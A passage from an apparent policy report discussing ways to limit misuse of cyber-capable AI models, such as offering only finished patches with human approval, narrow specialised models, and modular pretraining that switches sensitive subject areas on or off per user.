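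Customers often don't need to talk to the unrestricted model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, and that a user who receives only a finished patch or a security alert is much less dangerous. The company's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and list the flaws with suggested fixes, and a person has to approve every patch. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit, and neither can a thief using the customer's login. The thief might still be able to read the list of unpatched flaws, which would be dangerous for that customer. A thief who could also scan other people's code could find flaws in it.

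The institute describes a related option, in which a provider gives security teams a smaller model trained only for their kind of work. Someone who stole a team's account could misuse that model for hacking but not for biology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies how to get this effect from a single model, by training it to keep sensitive subjects in separate parts that can be switched on for some users and off for others. In one experiment, a model with 800 million parameters kept virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language separate. The largest models in the study had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have, so the method may not work as well at full scale. Even if it did, a thief who took over a security researcher's account could still use the model's cybersecurity abilities.
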